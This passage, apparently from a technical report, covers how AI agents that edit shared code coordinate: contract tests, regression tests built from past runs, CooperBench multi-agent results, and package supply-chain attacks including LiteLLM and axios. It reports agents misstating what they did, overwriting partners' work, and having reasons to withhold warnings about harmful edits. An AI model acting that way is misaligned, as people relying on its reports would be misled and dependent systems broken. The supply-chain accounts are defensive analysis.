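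On four benchmarks, ContrAgent performed about as well as methods that use a model as the judge and took far less time per call. The benchmarks tested how well the methods supervise agents' actions, not whether they catch the effects of edits to shared components. ContrAgent can check an assumption only if somebody has written a test for it, so the shop would still need something like the test for order 17.

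### Constraints in code and constraints in prompts

Many rules for agents exist only as sentences in a prompt. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined how 40 popular open-source agent systems constrain their models. They found 496 places where a program calls a model and uses the reply, and extracted 5,017 constraints from the code around them:

| How the program applies the constraint | Example | Share |
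|---|---|---|
| It withholds the ability to break it | TradingAgents gives one of its analysts only four tools | 7.6% |
| It checks in code | UFO checks that each reply has the required format | 70.5% |
| It only asks the model | TradingAgents asks for at most eight market indicators, with exact names | About 22% |

For 67% of the constraints that shape the request itself, programs asked the model to comply but did not check whether it did. Some of these constraints, such as an instruction to reason carefully, are hard to check. But 268 of them covered things that code could always check, such as the length of a list or which names are allowed. In the TradingAgents example, the code checks that the reply contains a tool call, but not how many indicators it requests or what they are called.

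This difference matters when agents edit shared prompts. If an agent shortens the prompt and drops the sentence about eight indicators, the constraint disappears and no test fails, whereas a check in code would still apply. Weng and colleagues studied fixed versions of the systems, so they did not measure how often edits remove constraints this way.

They also asked whether the existing constraints were adequate. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so they needed an independent standard. One model described what each call had to achieve, but not how the program did it. A second model, which never saw the code, used this description to list the constraints the call needed. Other models then compared this list with the constraints in the code, and human reviewers checked the results.

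The programs did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 constraints on these lists. At 82% of the call sites, the program ran checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of the sites met their whole contract. Meeting a whole contract is a very strict standard. A typical contract had four constraints, and if programs met each one independently 37% of the time, only about 2% of sites would meet all four. The median is more informative, and the median site met a third of its contract. Other analysts might have listed somewhat different constraints.

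Counting a program's checks can overstate how well it is protected. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional function that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. The function can end in six ways, five of which allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty or the request fails. A contract test for this function should include a case in which the model doesn't reply.

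### Self-Regression-Test, step by step

Since dependents often fail to write down what they need, another approach is to derive the tests from past work. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, do this for skills that an automatic editor keeps rewriting. For each skill, the system works as follows:

1. It keeps up to 64 earlier runs in which the agent used the skill, including failed ones.
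2. A language model turns these runs into eight tests. Each has a reworded version of an earlier task, a condition to check, and a label that marks a failure as critical or as a warning.
3. When the editor proposes a new version of the skill, the agent attempts the eight tasks with it.
4. If every test passes, the system commits the new version. If more than half of the tests end in critical failures, it rejects the proposal and keeps the old version.
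5. In all other cases, the editor receives the failed tests and may repair its proposal up to three times. The same eight tests decide each time. If any still fails after the third repair, the old version stays.

The conditions are of the three kinds described above. A program checks them where it can, and otherwise the majority of five model judgments decides. Conditions on the agent's steps can catch problems that don't show in the final answer. In one illustration, a skill removes duplicate search results and then ranks the rest. An edit installs a better ranking method but accidentally drops the duplicate removal. The answers stay correct on searches without duplicates, but the edited skill fails a test that requires the agent to remove duplicates before ranking. The editor then restores the missing step and keeps the new ranking method.

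Yi and colleagues tested the system with four automatic editors on three benchmarks. Old tasks supplied the first skills, new tasks prompted the edits, and a separate set of old tasks measured what the agent could still do at the end. The averages over the 12 combinations were:

| | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks solved after all the edits | 42.6% | 52.4% |
| New tasks solved | 55.1% | 54.1% |
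| Loss on old tasks | 13.9 points | 5.0 points |

With the tests, the agent still got worse at old tasks, but much more slowly. Across the combinations, the tests raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. They added about 14% to the running time at the default setting, and between 11.4% and 16.4% overall.

The system ultimately rejected 12.0% of proposals in the six combinations examined for rejections, so the gain did not come from refusing most edits. In one of these combinations, turning off the repair step raised the share of rejections from about 14% to 29% and lowered accuracy on new tasks from 60.9% to 57.7%.

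These experiments tested automatic edits to a single agent's skill library. They show that an edit made for one task can damage other tasks that use the same skill, and that tests from past runs can prevent much of the damage. With several agents, the system would need records of how each one used the skill, because if it had only the billing agent's runs, all eight tests might be about invoices.

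### Why the tests stay frozen during repair

If an edit fails its tests, the editor can change the edit or the tests. Yi and colleagues compared three ways of handling the tests during repair and counted how many of the repaired versions that the system accepted had made the agent worse at old tasks:

| Tests during repair | Accepted repairs that caused a regression |
|---|---|
| The same tests throughout | 9% |
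| New tests from past runs at each attempt | 13% |
| New tests written with the proposed edit in view | 24% |

The last method does worst because the model sees the edit before writing the test. After the billing agent's change, a model that looked at the new list_orders might reasonably write a test to check that cancelled orders don't appear. The test would pass, and the refund agent would still fail.

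Drawing new tests from past runs for each attempt avoids this problem, but it gives a bad edit several chances to pass. Suppose a random set of eight tests catches a fault 70% of the time. With one fixed set, the fault has a 30% chance of getting through. With a new set for the first attempt and for each of three repairs that don't fix the fault, the chance that at least one set misses it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

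It also helps if a different model writes the tests. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, old-task and new-task accuracy summed to 119.9 when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tests and 115.2 when GPT-5.1 wrote them. All five models tested did worst with their own tests, probably because a model overlooks the same things when writing tests as when doing the work.

The tests should change over time. By default, the system rewrites them after every 50 rounds of edits, using only runs of the version already in use. In one of the combinations, never updating the tests increased the loss on old tasks from 7.3 points to 10.6, because the tests no longer reflected how the agent used its skills. However, after the last update, the tests still protected only 78% of the kinds of behavior that the first tests protected.

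### The coverage bound

Yi and colleagues derive a limit on how much an accepted edit can harm old tasks. Suppose *n* old tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, depend on a skill, and let *d*ₜ be the drop in task *t*'s score. Call a task covered if passing the tests guarantees that its score does not fall. Coverage, *C*, is the share of the *n* tasks that are covered.

For a covered task, *d*ₜ is at most 0. For any other task, it is at most 1, because a score can't fall further than from 1 to 0. There are (1 − *C*) × *n* uncovered tasks, so

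average loss = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n* ≤ 1 − *C*.

Suppose the refund agent and other agents use a skill for 50 old tasks, and the tests cover 43 of them, or 86%. In the worst case, the edit turns all 7 uncovered tasks from complete success into complete failure, and the average success rate across the 50 tasks falls by 7/50, or 14 percentage points.

The bound assumes that the tests are never wrong about a covered task, that only one skill changes, and that somebody knows the true coverage. Yi and colleagues had to estimate coverage by counting a task as covered if it resembled one of the test inputs. This doesn't guarantee that its score is safe. If passing the tests gives false assurance for a share *e* of covered tasks, the expected loss can be as high as

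1 − *C* + *e* × *C*.

With *C* = 0.86 and *e* = 0.07, the error rate they measured for conditions judged by models, the limit rises from 14 to about 20 points.

In practice, 4.0% of covered tasks and 18% of uncovered tasks lost reward after an accepted edit. Out of every 100 tasks, that is about 3.4 covered and 2.5 uncovered. The total of about 6 is well below the bound of 14, but more than half of the tasks that lost reward were covered and supposed to be safe. The bound is useful for deciding where to add tests, since uncovered tasks were 4.5 times as likely to lose reward, but it does not guarantee safety. It also applies only to a single edit, and losses can accumulate over a series of edits if the tests cover different tasks each time.

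### Regressions that pass the tests

To measure errors directly, Yi and colleagues prepared 300 harmful edits and 300 harmless ones. The system accepted 11% of the harmful edits and blocked 8% of the harmless ones. It most often missed edits that narrowed a skill to suit the current task. One such edit restricted a skill to a single customer, and none of the eight tests involved any other customer. A set of twelve tests caught this edit.

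The system did worse with faults it wasn't designed for. It missed 34% of edits that left data behind for later calls, and 47% of edits that caused an irreversible action, such as sending a message before checking it. Each test starts from a clean state, so it can't show how one call affects the next. The price cache described earlier would therefore be hard to catch, since the wrong price appears only if someone looked up the item before the bulk update.

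A small test on real edits had similar results. The researchers checked what the system would have done with 204 pull requests from a public collection of skills. Of these, 23 had later needed a repair because they broke something that used to work. The system would have rejected 7 of the 23, sent 4 back for repair and accepted the other 12. It would also have rejected 9 pull requests that never needed such a repair, although some of these may have caused problems that nobody fixed.

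### Testing two edits together

Skills that change at the same time can interfere with each other, as code edits can. Yi and colleagues constructed 180 episodes in which the editor changed two skills that used the same helper function. They compared three ways of deciding whether to accept the edits:

| Method | Both skills still work | One broken | Both broken | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
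| Test each skill separately | 71.2% | 19.9% | 8.9% | 14.0% |
| Accept one edit, then test the second against the first skill's contract | 75.4% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| Also test the shared helper after both edits | 81.6% | 15.3% | 3.1% | 16.3% |

The third method runs inputs that involve both skills after both edits are in place, and undoes both edits if the result is worse. It made cases with both skills broken about two-thirds less common and added little time, but at least one skill was still broken in 18.4% of episodes. The researchers chose pairs of skills that shared a helper, so these rates do not show how often simultaneous edits conflict in ordinary use.

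The joint test caught 71% of the regressions between skills that the separate tests had missed. It caught only 53% when the skills shared stored data instead of a helper, and 52% when five skills changed at once. To write a joint test, someone has to anticipate how the components will interact. For the price cache, the test would look up a chair, change its price with bulk_update and look it up again. Neither agent had a reason to write that test while working alone.

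### Do contracts preserve mistakes?

A test based on past behavior can preserve a mistake. If the shop had recorded the old invoices as correct, a contract test would require the billing agent to keep charging customers who had cancelled. Yi and colleagues tested this by recording wrong outputs as correct for 60 skills and proposing the right fix for each. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes. In 9% of cases, the repair step changed the fix back to the faulty behavior.

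The researchers then allowed the system to retire a test when the new answer contradicted the test but matched a known correct answer. The share of fixes that were blocked fell to 8%, while the share of harmful edits it missed rose only from 11% to 12%. This is good evidence that retiring tests can unblock most of these fixes, but only where a correct answer is available from another source. In ordinary work there is often no such answer, so the system can't distinguish an edit that corrects an old mistake from one that breaks something.

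Contracts can also make change easier. Robinson's provider could remove the stock field because the consumers' tests showed nobody needed it. Without those tests, a cautious developer might have kept it indefinitely. But Robinson warns that unreasonable demands from consumers can distort a provider's design, and that "a breaking change is still a breaking change" even when a contract reveals it in advance.

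If the billing agent could delete the refund agent's test whenever it failed, the test would offer no more protection than one written to fit the edit. In Song's approach, an accountable person decides what behavior is intended, and a retired rule keeps its identifier so that older records still make sense. GitLab's *Contract testing* treats a failed contract as the start of a "meaningful conversation" between the two sides.

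Reviewers seem to make better decisions when they can see the tests. Yi and colleagues asked 18 graduate students in software engineering to judge whether edits to skills were harmful. The students were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the diff and 84.6% of the time when they also saw the tests. They also took about a third less time with the tests.

In the shop, the refund agent could switch to a new function that returns only cancelled orders, and its contract test could be rewritten to check that function. No agent would then need the old test, and once the shop had retired it, the billing agent could safely remove cancelled orders from list_orders.

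## Does it help when agents tell each other what they are changing?

A contract test protects the refund agent only if somebody thought to write it. The billing agent could also announce its edit to list_orders and let the refund agent judge whether the edit matters. An announcement takes little effort and could reach agents whose needs nobody has written down. In most experiments on such announcements, two agents edited the same code, so the results are direct evidence of how agents affect one another.

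### What a useful warning contains

A notice from the billing agent could read:

```text
Component: list_orders
Before:    returns every order for the month
After:     leaves out cancelled orders
Affects:   agents that look for cancelled orders (refund agent),
           and agents that read their reports (forecasting agent)
Starts:    when this change merges, June 28
```

The notice needs to describe both the old and the new behavior, because the refund agent may not know it relied on the old one. A notice of "Fixed a bug in the invoices" would be true but useless to that agent. The list of affected agents comes from the dependency graph, so it omits any agent whose dependency is missing from the graph.

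The refund agent needs the notice before its next report. When two agents are editing at once, the notice has to arrive earlier, before the recipient builds on the old behavior. At that point the sender may not have decided exactly what to change. This problem didn't arise in STALE, where the messages were accurate and written in advance.

### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested messages that agents write themselves. The researchers wrote new features for 12 open-source libraries and paired them into 652 tasks. The two features in each task are compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing a joint solution, but they usually involve the same code. The researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted in 77.3% of tasks.

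Each agent saw only its own feature and worked in its own copy of the code. The agents could message each other at any time, and each message appeared in the recipient's next prompt. A program then merged the two patches, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation, and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features.

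| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Pairs of agents solved far fewer tasks than single agents. Letting the pairs message each other made no measurable difference, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

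Messages did reduce textual conflicts for four of the five models. Pairs that shared a plan in the first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, though pairs that plan early may also be better in other ways. Agents can avoid textual conflicts just by agreeing on where each will edit, but to pass the tests they also have to agree on what the code should do.

In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a library for text templates. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and who would edit what. The first agent's option, case_sensitive, was supposed to be off by default. The second agent added both options to avoid a conflict and reported that case_sensitive was on by default. The first agent never corrected the error.

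### A clean merge that lost two functions

Another failure involved Outlines, a Python library for working with language models:

1. Agent A added two functions, register_filter and unregister_filter, to the file that defines prompts. It told agent B which lines its code occupied.
2. Agent B rewrote the Prompt class in the same file. It described the rewrite to agent A and predicted that the merge would combine their changes cleanly.
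3. The merge reported no conflicts, but agent A's functions were gone.
4. The tests failed because they could not import register_filter.

Khatua and colleagues report that agent B's rewrite covered the region where agent A had added its functions. Git normally stops a merge when edits overlap like this, so the benchmark's own merging procedure may have contributed to the result.

Both agents had described their edits, but neither could see the other's branch, so agent B's prediction was a guess. Doing a trial merge and then importing register_filter from it would have exposed the loss while both agents were still working. Myers's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* lists checking more often how well the code fits together as one possible remedy.

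The researchers also reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or promised something its partner couldn't check. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions. Clearer messages alone would therefore probably have prevented only a minority of these failures.

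### Results with newer models

GPT-5.5 did better on the same benchmark, according to results CooperBench (2026) published in May. A single agent solved 56% of the tasks, and two agents that could fetch each other's code through Git solved 51%. The gap was much smaller than GPT-5's, but the researchers had changed the setup as well as the model.

A third arrangement, in which one agent led and combined both agents' work and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad, reached 61%. On a subset of tasks, it solved 31 of 50, but only 15 of 46 without the scratchpad and 20 of 48 without the task list. CooperBench (2026) found that with a different surrounding program, the team scored only 2 points higher than a single agent, a difference that could be chance.

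Giving agents access to each other's code also caused a new kind of failure, in which both agents submitted the same patch. This happened in 32% of the pairs that shared code through Git. CooperBench attributes it to agents pulling in each other's work until only one of the two features was left.

In the most recent test, Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the two groups of tasks described earlier, one requiring changes to the same code and the other requiring separate but compatible pieces of code.

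| Arrangement | Same code | Compatible code | Token cost, same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent knows of the other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Each knows that another agent exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Free messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| Messages, and each sees the other's task | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
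| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |

The differences among the first four rows could be due to chance, since the first group had only 50 tasks and the second had 35. In larger tests with open-weight models, messages produced small but real gains. Seeing the other agent's task helped far more on the same-code tasks.

On same-code tasks, 88% of these agents' conversations covered the code in dispute, but agents often read messages too late or not at all because they checked for them mainly at the start and end of their work. They never read about a third of the messages, and they read less than a quarter before their first edit. This is partly because an agent had to run a command to see its messages. The program running the agents could deliver messages automatically, as the one in CooperBench did, although the older models there gained nothing from it.

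Agreement didn't reliably prevent conflicts either. Of the runs in which agents working on the same code reached a specific agreement, 61% still ended in a textual conflict. In some of these runs, both agents had written the agreed design but in slightly different words.

### Does a fuller specification work better?

Agents need fewer messages if a shared description settles the important choices before they start. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested this on 51 Python classes (a class is a group of functions that share stored data). Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of the functions without communicating. Their instructions told one to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, so they were likely to clash unless the description settled the matter. The table gives the share of tests passed:

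| Description | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full, without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified, with no data structures named | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names, inputs and outputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Removing detail from the description hurt both arrangements by about the same amount, and even the full description left a gap of 30 points between them. Part of that gap arose because only the single agent saw the code that sets up the shared data. When every agent saw it, the gap averaged 15.7 points. The agents still had opposing instructions, so they might do better without them.

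Chacón Sartori also built a conflict detector that compares the structure of the two agents' code without using a model. It looks for mismatches, such as one agent's code treating a value as a list and the other's treating it as a dictionary. It flagged 63% of the failed tasks, and 75% of the tasks it flagged had failed. When agents got the barest description, 96.7% of the flagged tasks had failed. But 43 of the 51 tasks failed with that description, so flagging tasks at random would have been right 84% of the time.

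In a further experiment, a third agent had to combine two halves written from the barest description:

| What the third agent received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| The barest description | 52.7% |
| The barest description and the conflict report | 52.7% |
| The full description | 88.9% |
| The full description and the conflict report | 82.3% |

The full description helped much more than the conflict report, which could show that a list clashed with a dictionary but not which was correct. The 88.9% score is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks, because an agent with the full description could rewrite the class itself, and a single agent scored 88.3%. Still, the result supports stating the intended behavior in notices, because an agent told only that two edits clash has to guess how to resolve it.

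### Reserving files and taking turns

An agent can also reserve a file before editing it, so that others have to wait. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) extends this idea by having each agent declare which version it starts from, what it will change, what it might change later and what it relies on. A program with fixed rules decides which agents may work at the same time. If one agent changes something that another declared it relies on, the program marks the second agent's work as out of date until that agent revises its plan.

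The shop would need this last feature because the refund agent uses list_orders but never edits it, so an ordinary file reservation would not alert it to the billing agent's edit.

In a trial on six pairs of CooperBench features, agents succeeded on two pairs when they worked in parallel without reservations, three with more flexible reservations, four when they always took turns, and all six with strict reservations. The strict reservations also made agents take turns on all six pairs, so waiting alone can't explain why they did better than ordinary turn-taking. Nikolaev presents the trial only as a check that the mechanism works.

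Taking turns is better supported. In the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, it raised success on same-code tasks from 16% to 54% with about the same number of tokens, because the second agent could read finished code. But when the second agent also received the first one's edit history, it overwrote the first one's work in 30% of handovers, versus 15% without the history. It often compared the earlier edits with its own task, took them for failed attempts and replaced them. A notice should therefore make clear that another agent still needs the new behavior.

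| Method | What it reveals | What it can miss | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Whatever the sender mentions | Needs the sender doesn't know about | Writing, reading and replying |
| Shared specification | Intended behavior and data formats | Decisions made after work begins | Writing it before anyone starts |
| File reservations | Who is editing which file | What the edit does, and who uses the file | Waiting when edits overlap |
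| Working in sequence | The finished edit | The later agent's needs, when the first agent works | Waiting for all earlier work |

If two edits take 20 and 30 minutes, they take 30 minutes in parallel and 50 in sequence. Ten 20-minute edits in sequence take over three hours. Combining parallel work also takes time. In CooperBench's GPT-5.5 results, the lead agent typically kept working for 2 minutes 12 seconds after its partner finished, which was half the typical task time.

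### Why would an agent warn the others?

Suppose that a warning costs the editing agent *c* and has a probability *q* of preventing a loss *L* to its dependents. It is worth sending if

*q* × *L* > *c*.

In the shop, *L* is $600. If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is $2, a warning is worth $300 to the dependents. But sending it lowers the billing agent's own result from $300 to $298, so an agent rewarded only for that result has a reason to stay silent. That reason is stronger if a warning might lead the refund agent to object and delay the edit.

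The experiments don't show agents withholding warnings for this reason. In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, the two agents had separate tasks, yet both sent messages in about 94% of runs. But their instructions encouraged them to share their plans, and nobody measured how often they would have volunteered a warning without that encouragement.

Agents that check only their own work can miss failures in the combined code. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the tests for its own task, each passed them in 98% of the same-code tasks, but the combined code passed both sets in only 38%. A single agent with both sets of tests succeeded in 98%. With both sets, two agents would at least see that their combined code fails. The study did not test pairs this way, so it did not measure how often they would then fix the problem.

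A shared objective might also change what agents do. The agents that saw each other's tasks were also told that both requirements must hold after the merge. Their separate patches passed their own tests less often than those of agents that only exchanged messages (56% and 70%, compared with 72% and 92%), but their joint success rate was higher (56%, compared with 20%). In 15% of their runs, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew. An agent rewarded only for its own patch would have no reason to do either. Because these agents were given both the extra information and the shared goal, the effects of the two can't be separated.

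Research on cooperative AI offers some indirect support. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play cooperative games in which all players share one reward. The programs coordinated well with independently developed partners. *CoRe-Code* (2026) trained a planning agent and a coding agent together, and results on most benchmarks were worst without the training for collaboration. Neither study tested warnings about edits or compared shared rewards with separate ones.

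A team can also require the warning before merging, so that the editing agent can't finish its task without it. In Du and colleagues' system, agents propose and adopt such rules, and the software enforces them. One rule required an agent that changed a public interface to compare it with the written contract and supply current test results before approval. On 47 CooperBench pairs with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent succeeded on 26, two ordinary agents on 13 and two agents in this system on 28. Enforcement was not the only difference between this system and the ordinary agents, but a separate experiment isolated its effect more closely. When agents could write rules but the software didn't enforce them, the share of specifications that the merged code fully met fell from 22.2% to 15.0%.

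## What do broken and malicious package updates teach?

In the experiments on messages, each agent could write to a partner, but the developer of a public software package may have thousands of users and know almost none of them. Package updates have reached strangers' programs for decades, so there are good records of how they cause harm. People made most of the updates described here, so these cases show directly how changes spread through shared code but are only indirect evidence about agents.

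### Packages, registries and automatic updates

A package is code that a developer publishes for others to install. Registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python store and distribute packages. A project lists the packages it needs, which are its direct dependencies. When someone installs the project, a package manager downloads those packages, then any others that they need, and so on. These additional packages are indirect dependencies. A short list can bring in hundreds of them that the project's developers have never looked at.

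The list often gives a range of acceptable versions instead of an exact one. These ranges usually rely on semantic versioning, a convention for numbering releases. A version such as 1.14.0 has three numbers:

- The first goes up when a release may break programs that use the package (a major release).
- The second goes up when a release adds something but existing uses still work (a minor release).
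- The third goes up when a release only fixes faults (a patch release).

In npm, the range ^1.14.0 accepts 1.14.1 and 1.15.0 but not 2.0.0. A project with this range can receive a new release the next time somebody installs it, even if the project's own files haven't changed. This is convenient for security fixes, but it also means the developers accept future releases before they can review them.

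### Four updates that went wrong

On March 22, 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu deleted left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package that adds characters to the start of a piece of text. He removed all his packages from the npm registry after it gave one package's name to the messaging company Kik.

In March 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc, a package that lets programs exchange data, released two updates that reportedly overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus. A week later, he added a package that put a text file protesting the war in Ukraine on users' desktops.

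In the two cases from March 2026, outsiders published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call many models in the same way, and of axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests.

| Package | What changed | Who received it | First visible sign | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | Its developer deleted it | Anyone installing a project that needed it | Failed installations | npm restored it after about two hours |
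| node-ipc | Its maintainer added destructive code, then a protest message | Projects that accepted new versions automatically | Overwritten files, then a message on the desktop | Affected projects such as Unity Hub released fixes |
| LiteLLM | Attackers added code that stole passwords and keys | Anyone installing the newest version | A computer that ran out of memory | PyPI blocked it after 2 hours 32 minutes |
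| axios | Attackers added a program for controlling computers remotely | Anyone installing the newest version | Outside detections and user reports | npm removed it after 2 hours 54 minutes |

Official accounts of the LiteLLM case differ on how long the malicious releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC on March 24. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the longer time in the table and counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions combined would have had only about 68,000 installs in 40 minutes. The longer window fits the download count much better, and PyPI also blocked the releases itself.

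Many LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was newest. At the normal rate, there would be about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes, and the malicious versions accounted for about 46% of that number. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs did not specify a fixed version. Many of these installs probably came from automated systems, so the number of people affected is likely to be much smaller than the number of downloads.

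### How the updates spread

Many of the projects that failed in 2016 depended on left-pad only through Babel, a popular tool for converting JavaScript code. Another developer quickly published a replacement as version 1.0.0, but projects that required version 0.0.3 kept failing until npm restored the original. The node-ipc updates reached some users of Vue.js, a framework for building web pages, because Vue.js required node-ipc without specifying a version.

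The LiteLLM attack began with a different project. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces it to Trivy, a tool that checks software for security problems. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how it then reached their own company's releases:

1. On March 19, attackers changed the version labels in a repository for running Trivy, so that existing labels pointed to a malicious release.
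2. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy without fixing its version and ran the malicious release during a scan.
3. Every stage of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The malicious scanner could read them.
4. The attackers used the stolen passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.
5. Anyone who installed the newest LiteLLM received the malicious code. Some received it indirectly, through agent frameworks or MCP servers that depended on LiteLLM.

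The attackers never changed LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so a reviewer who read every commit would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) was also safe because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

If a developer installs a malicious package, the attackers may steal that developer's publishing passwords and use them to compromise more packages. The Trivy attack led to malicious releases of at least one other PyPI package, telnyx, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. In the branching model described earlier, such an attack keeps growing if each compromised package leads to more than one other on average.

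*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how attackers deceived him over two weeks, using a fake company and an online meeting. During the meeting, he installed what he thought was a missing software component, which gave the attackers access to his npm account. They published version 1.14.1, which looked like a routine fix to 1.14.0 and which the range ^1.14.0 would accept. The malicious code was in a new dependency rather than in axios itself, so installing this version of axios also installed the malicious code.

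According to Datadog Security Labs, 174,000 other npm packages depend on axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week. At that rate, it would have about 1.7 million downloads in 2 hours and 54 minutes. Most of these may have been of older, safe versions, but the total shows how much can depend on one maintainer's account.

### How people noticed and stopped them

Deleting left-pad caused an immediate error that named the missing package. The LiteLLM attackers wanted their code to go unnoticed, but a mistake in it led to its discovery. In one of the two releases, the code ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, repeating until a user's computer ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and 13 reports in all. Without this mistake, the releases might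 have stayed available for longer.

Outside parties first detected the axios attack about 40 minutes after the first malicious release. Users reported the problem on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 UTC, another contributor told the community about the deleted reports and contacted npm directly. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

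A registry can immediately stop all downloads of a release, but it can't undo what the release has already done. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on their systems, because removing the package would not make the stolen ones safe. Removing a package can also cause harm, as it did with left-pad. npm later barred developers from deleting a package more than 24 hours after publication if another project depends on it.

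### Honest updates that break things

An update meant to improve a package can also cause trouble. In July 2026, a LiteLLM update made agents more expensive to run without causing any errors. Model providers can store their work on the beginning of a request, so that a later request with the same beginning costs less. The update changed where LiteLLM placed certain instructions when Claude Code used Amazon's Bedrock service, so most of the stored work no longer matched new requests.

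For customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that could reuse stored work fell from about 90% to 25–45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The agents' answers were still correct, so testing the answers would not have caught the problem. LiteLLM released a fix six days after the problem began and added tests that fail on the faulty code.

Two changes from February 2026 had more obvious effects. A correction for users of OpenAI's software made LiteLLM send an extra value to vLLM, a program for running models. vLLM rejected the value, so every request of one type failed, and the incident lasted about three hours. The other change was meant to close old database connections, but it also closed active connections to model providers. Requests failed with errors, yet the fix took six days. Visible errors let users notice a problem, but they don't guarantee a quick repair.

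Like the edit to list_orders, the change to database connections was right for one use of a shared component and wrong for another.

### How often semantic versioning fails

If list_orders were a public package, the billing agent would probably have published its edit as a patch release, because the edit corrected the invoices. But it was a breaking change for the refund agent. Semantic versioning requires publishers to judge whether existing uses will still work, but they may not know what those uses are. An attacker can also choose any version number, as the axios case shows.

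*Breaking Bad?* and the npm study *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) both measured how often minor and patch releases contain breaking changes, which they are supposed to avoid. The npm study found that breaking changes in these releases had caused failures in 11.7% of the clients it examined, meaning packages that use other packages.

The 11.7% is the share of clients with at least one update that caused a failure, so the failure rate per update can be much lower. If each client had received 50 updates with the same independent chance of failure, a rate of about 0.25% per update would produce the 11.7%. Tests can also miss silent changes, such as the one that made Claude Code more expensive, so the count may leave out some affected clients.

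In *Breaking Bad?*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) examined 119,879 package upgrades on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, and found that 83.4% followed semantic versioning. An earlier study of the same registry had concluded that developers made breaking changes with little regard for the convention. Ochoa and colleagues found that compliance was better than the earlier study had suggested and had improved over time.

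The 11.7% and 16.6% figures measure different things, so they don't show whether npm or Maven Central is safer. The Maven figure counts releases that broke the convention, even if the change affected a function that nobody used. The npm figure counts clients that failed, and a single release can cause thousands of those failures.

### Agents and package attacks since August 2026

Attackers have begun to spread malicious code through shared skills, as they do through packages. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that stole passwords. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. A user who checked such a skill only when installing it could have approved a harmless version and received the malicious code later.

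In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, this time through a system that its own agents used. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that the company had built a platform where agents could propose edits to its code. The platform held a GitHub access key belonging to the owner of all the company's repositories, so the key allowed far more than proposing edits. In May, someone had accidentally published the platform's master key. The company removed it from public view but never canceled it.

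On October 10, the attackers used the master key to enter the platform and take the owner's access key. On October 21, they published a malicious release, which was available on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. The attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's release process in March, but this time they used it, so the release carried the company's signature. A signature can show which process produced a release, but not whether someone had taken control of that process.

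Earlier that week, LiteLLM had also relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office, but for a time any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attackers had stolen keys belonging to two engineers and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's key would have let the attackers remove the rule, so the usual version might not have stopped them.

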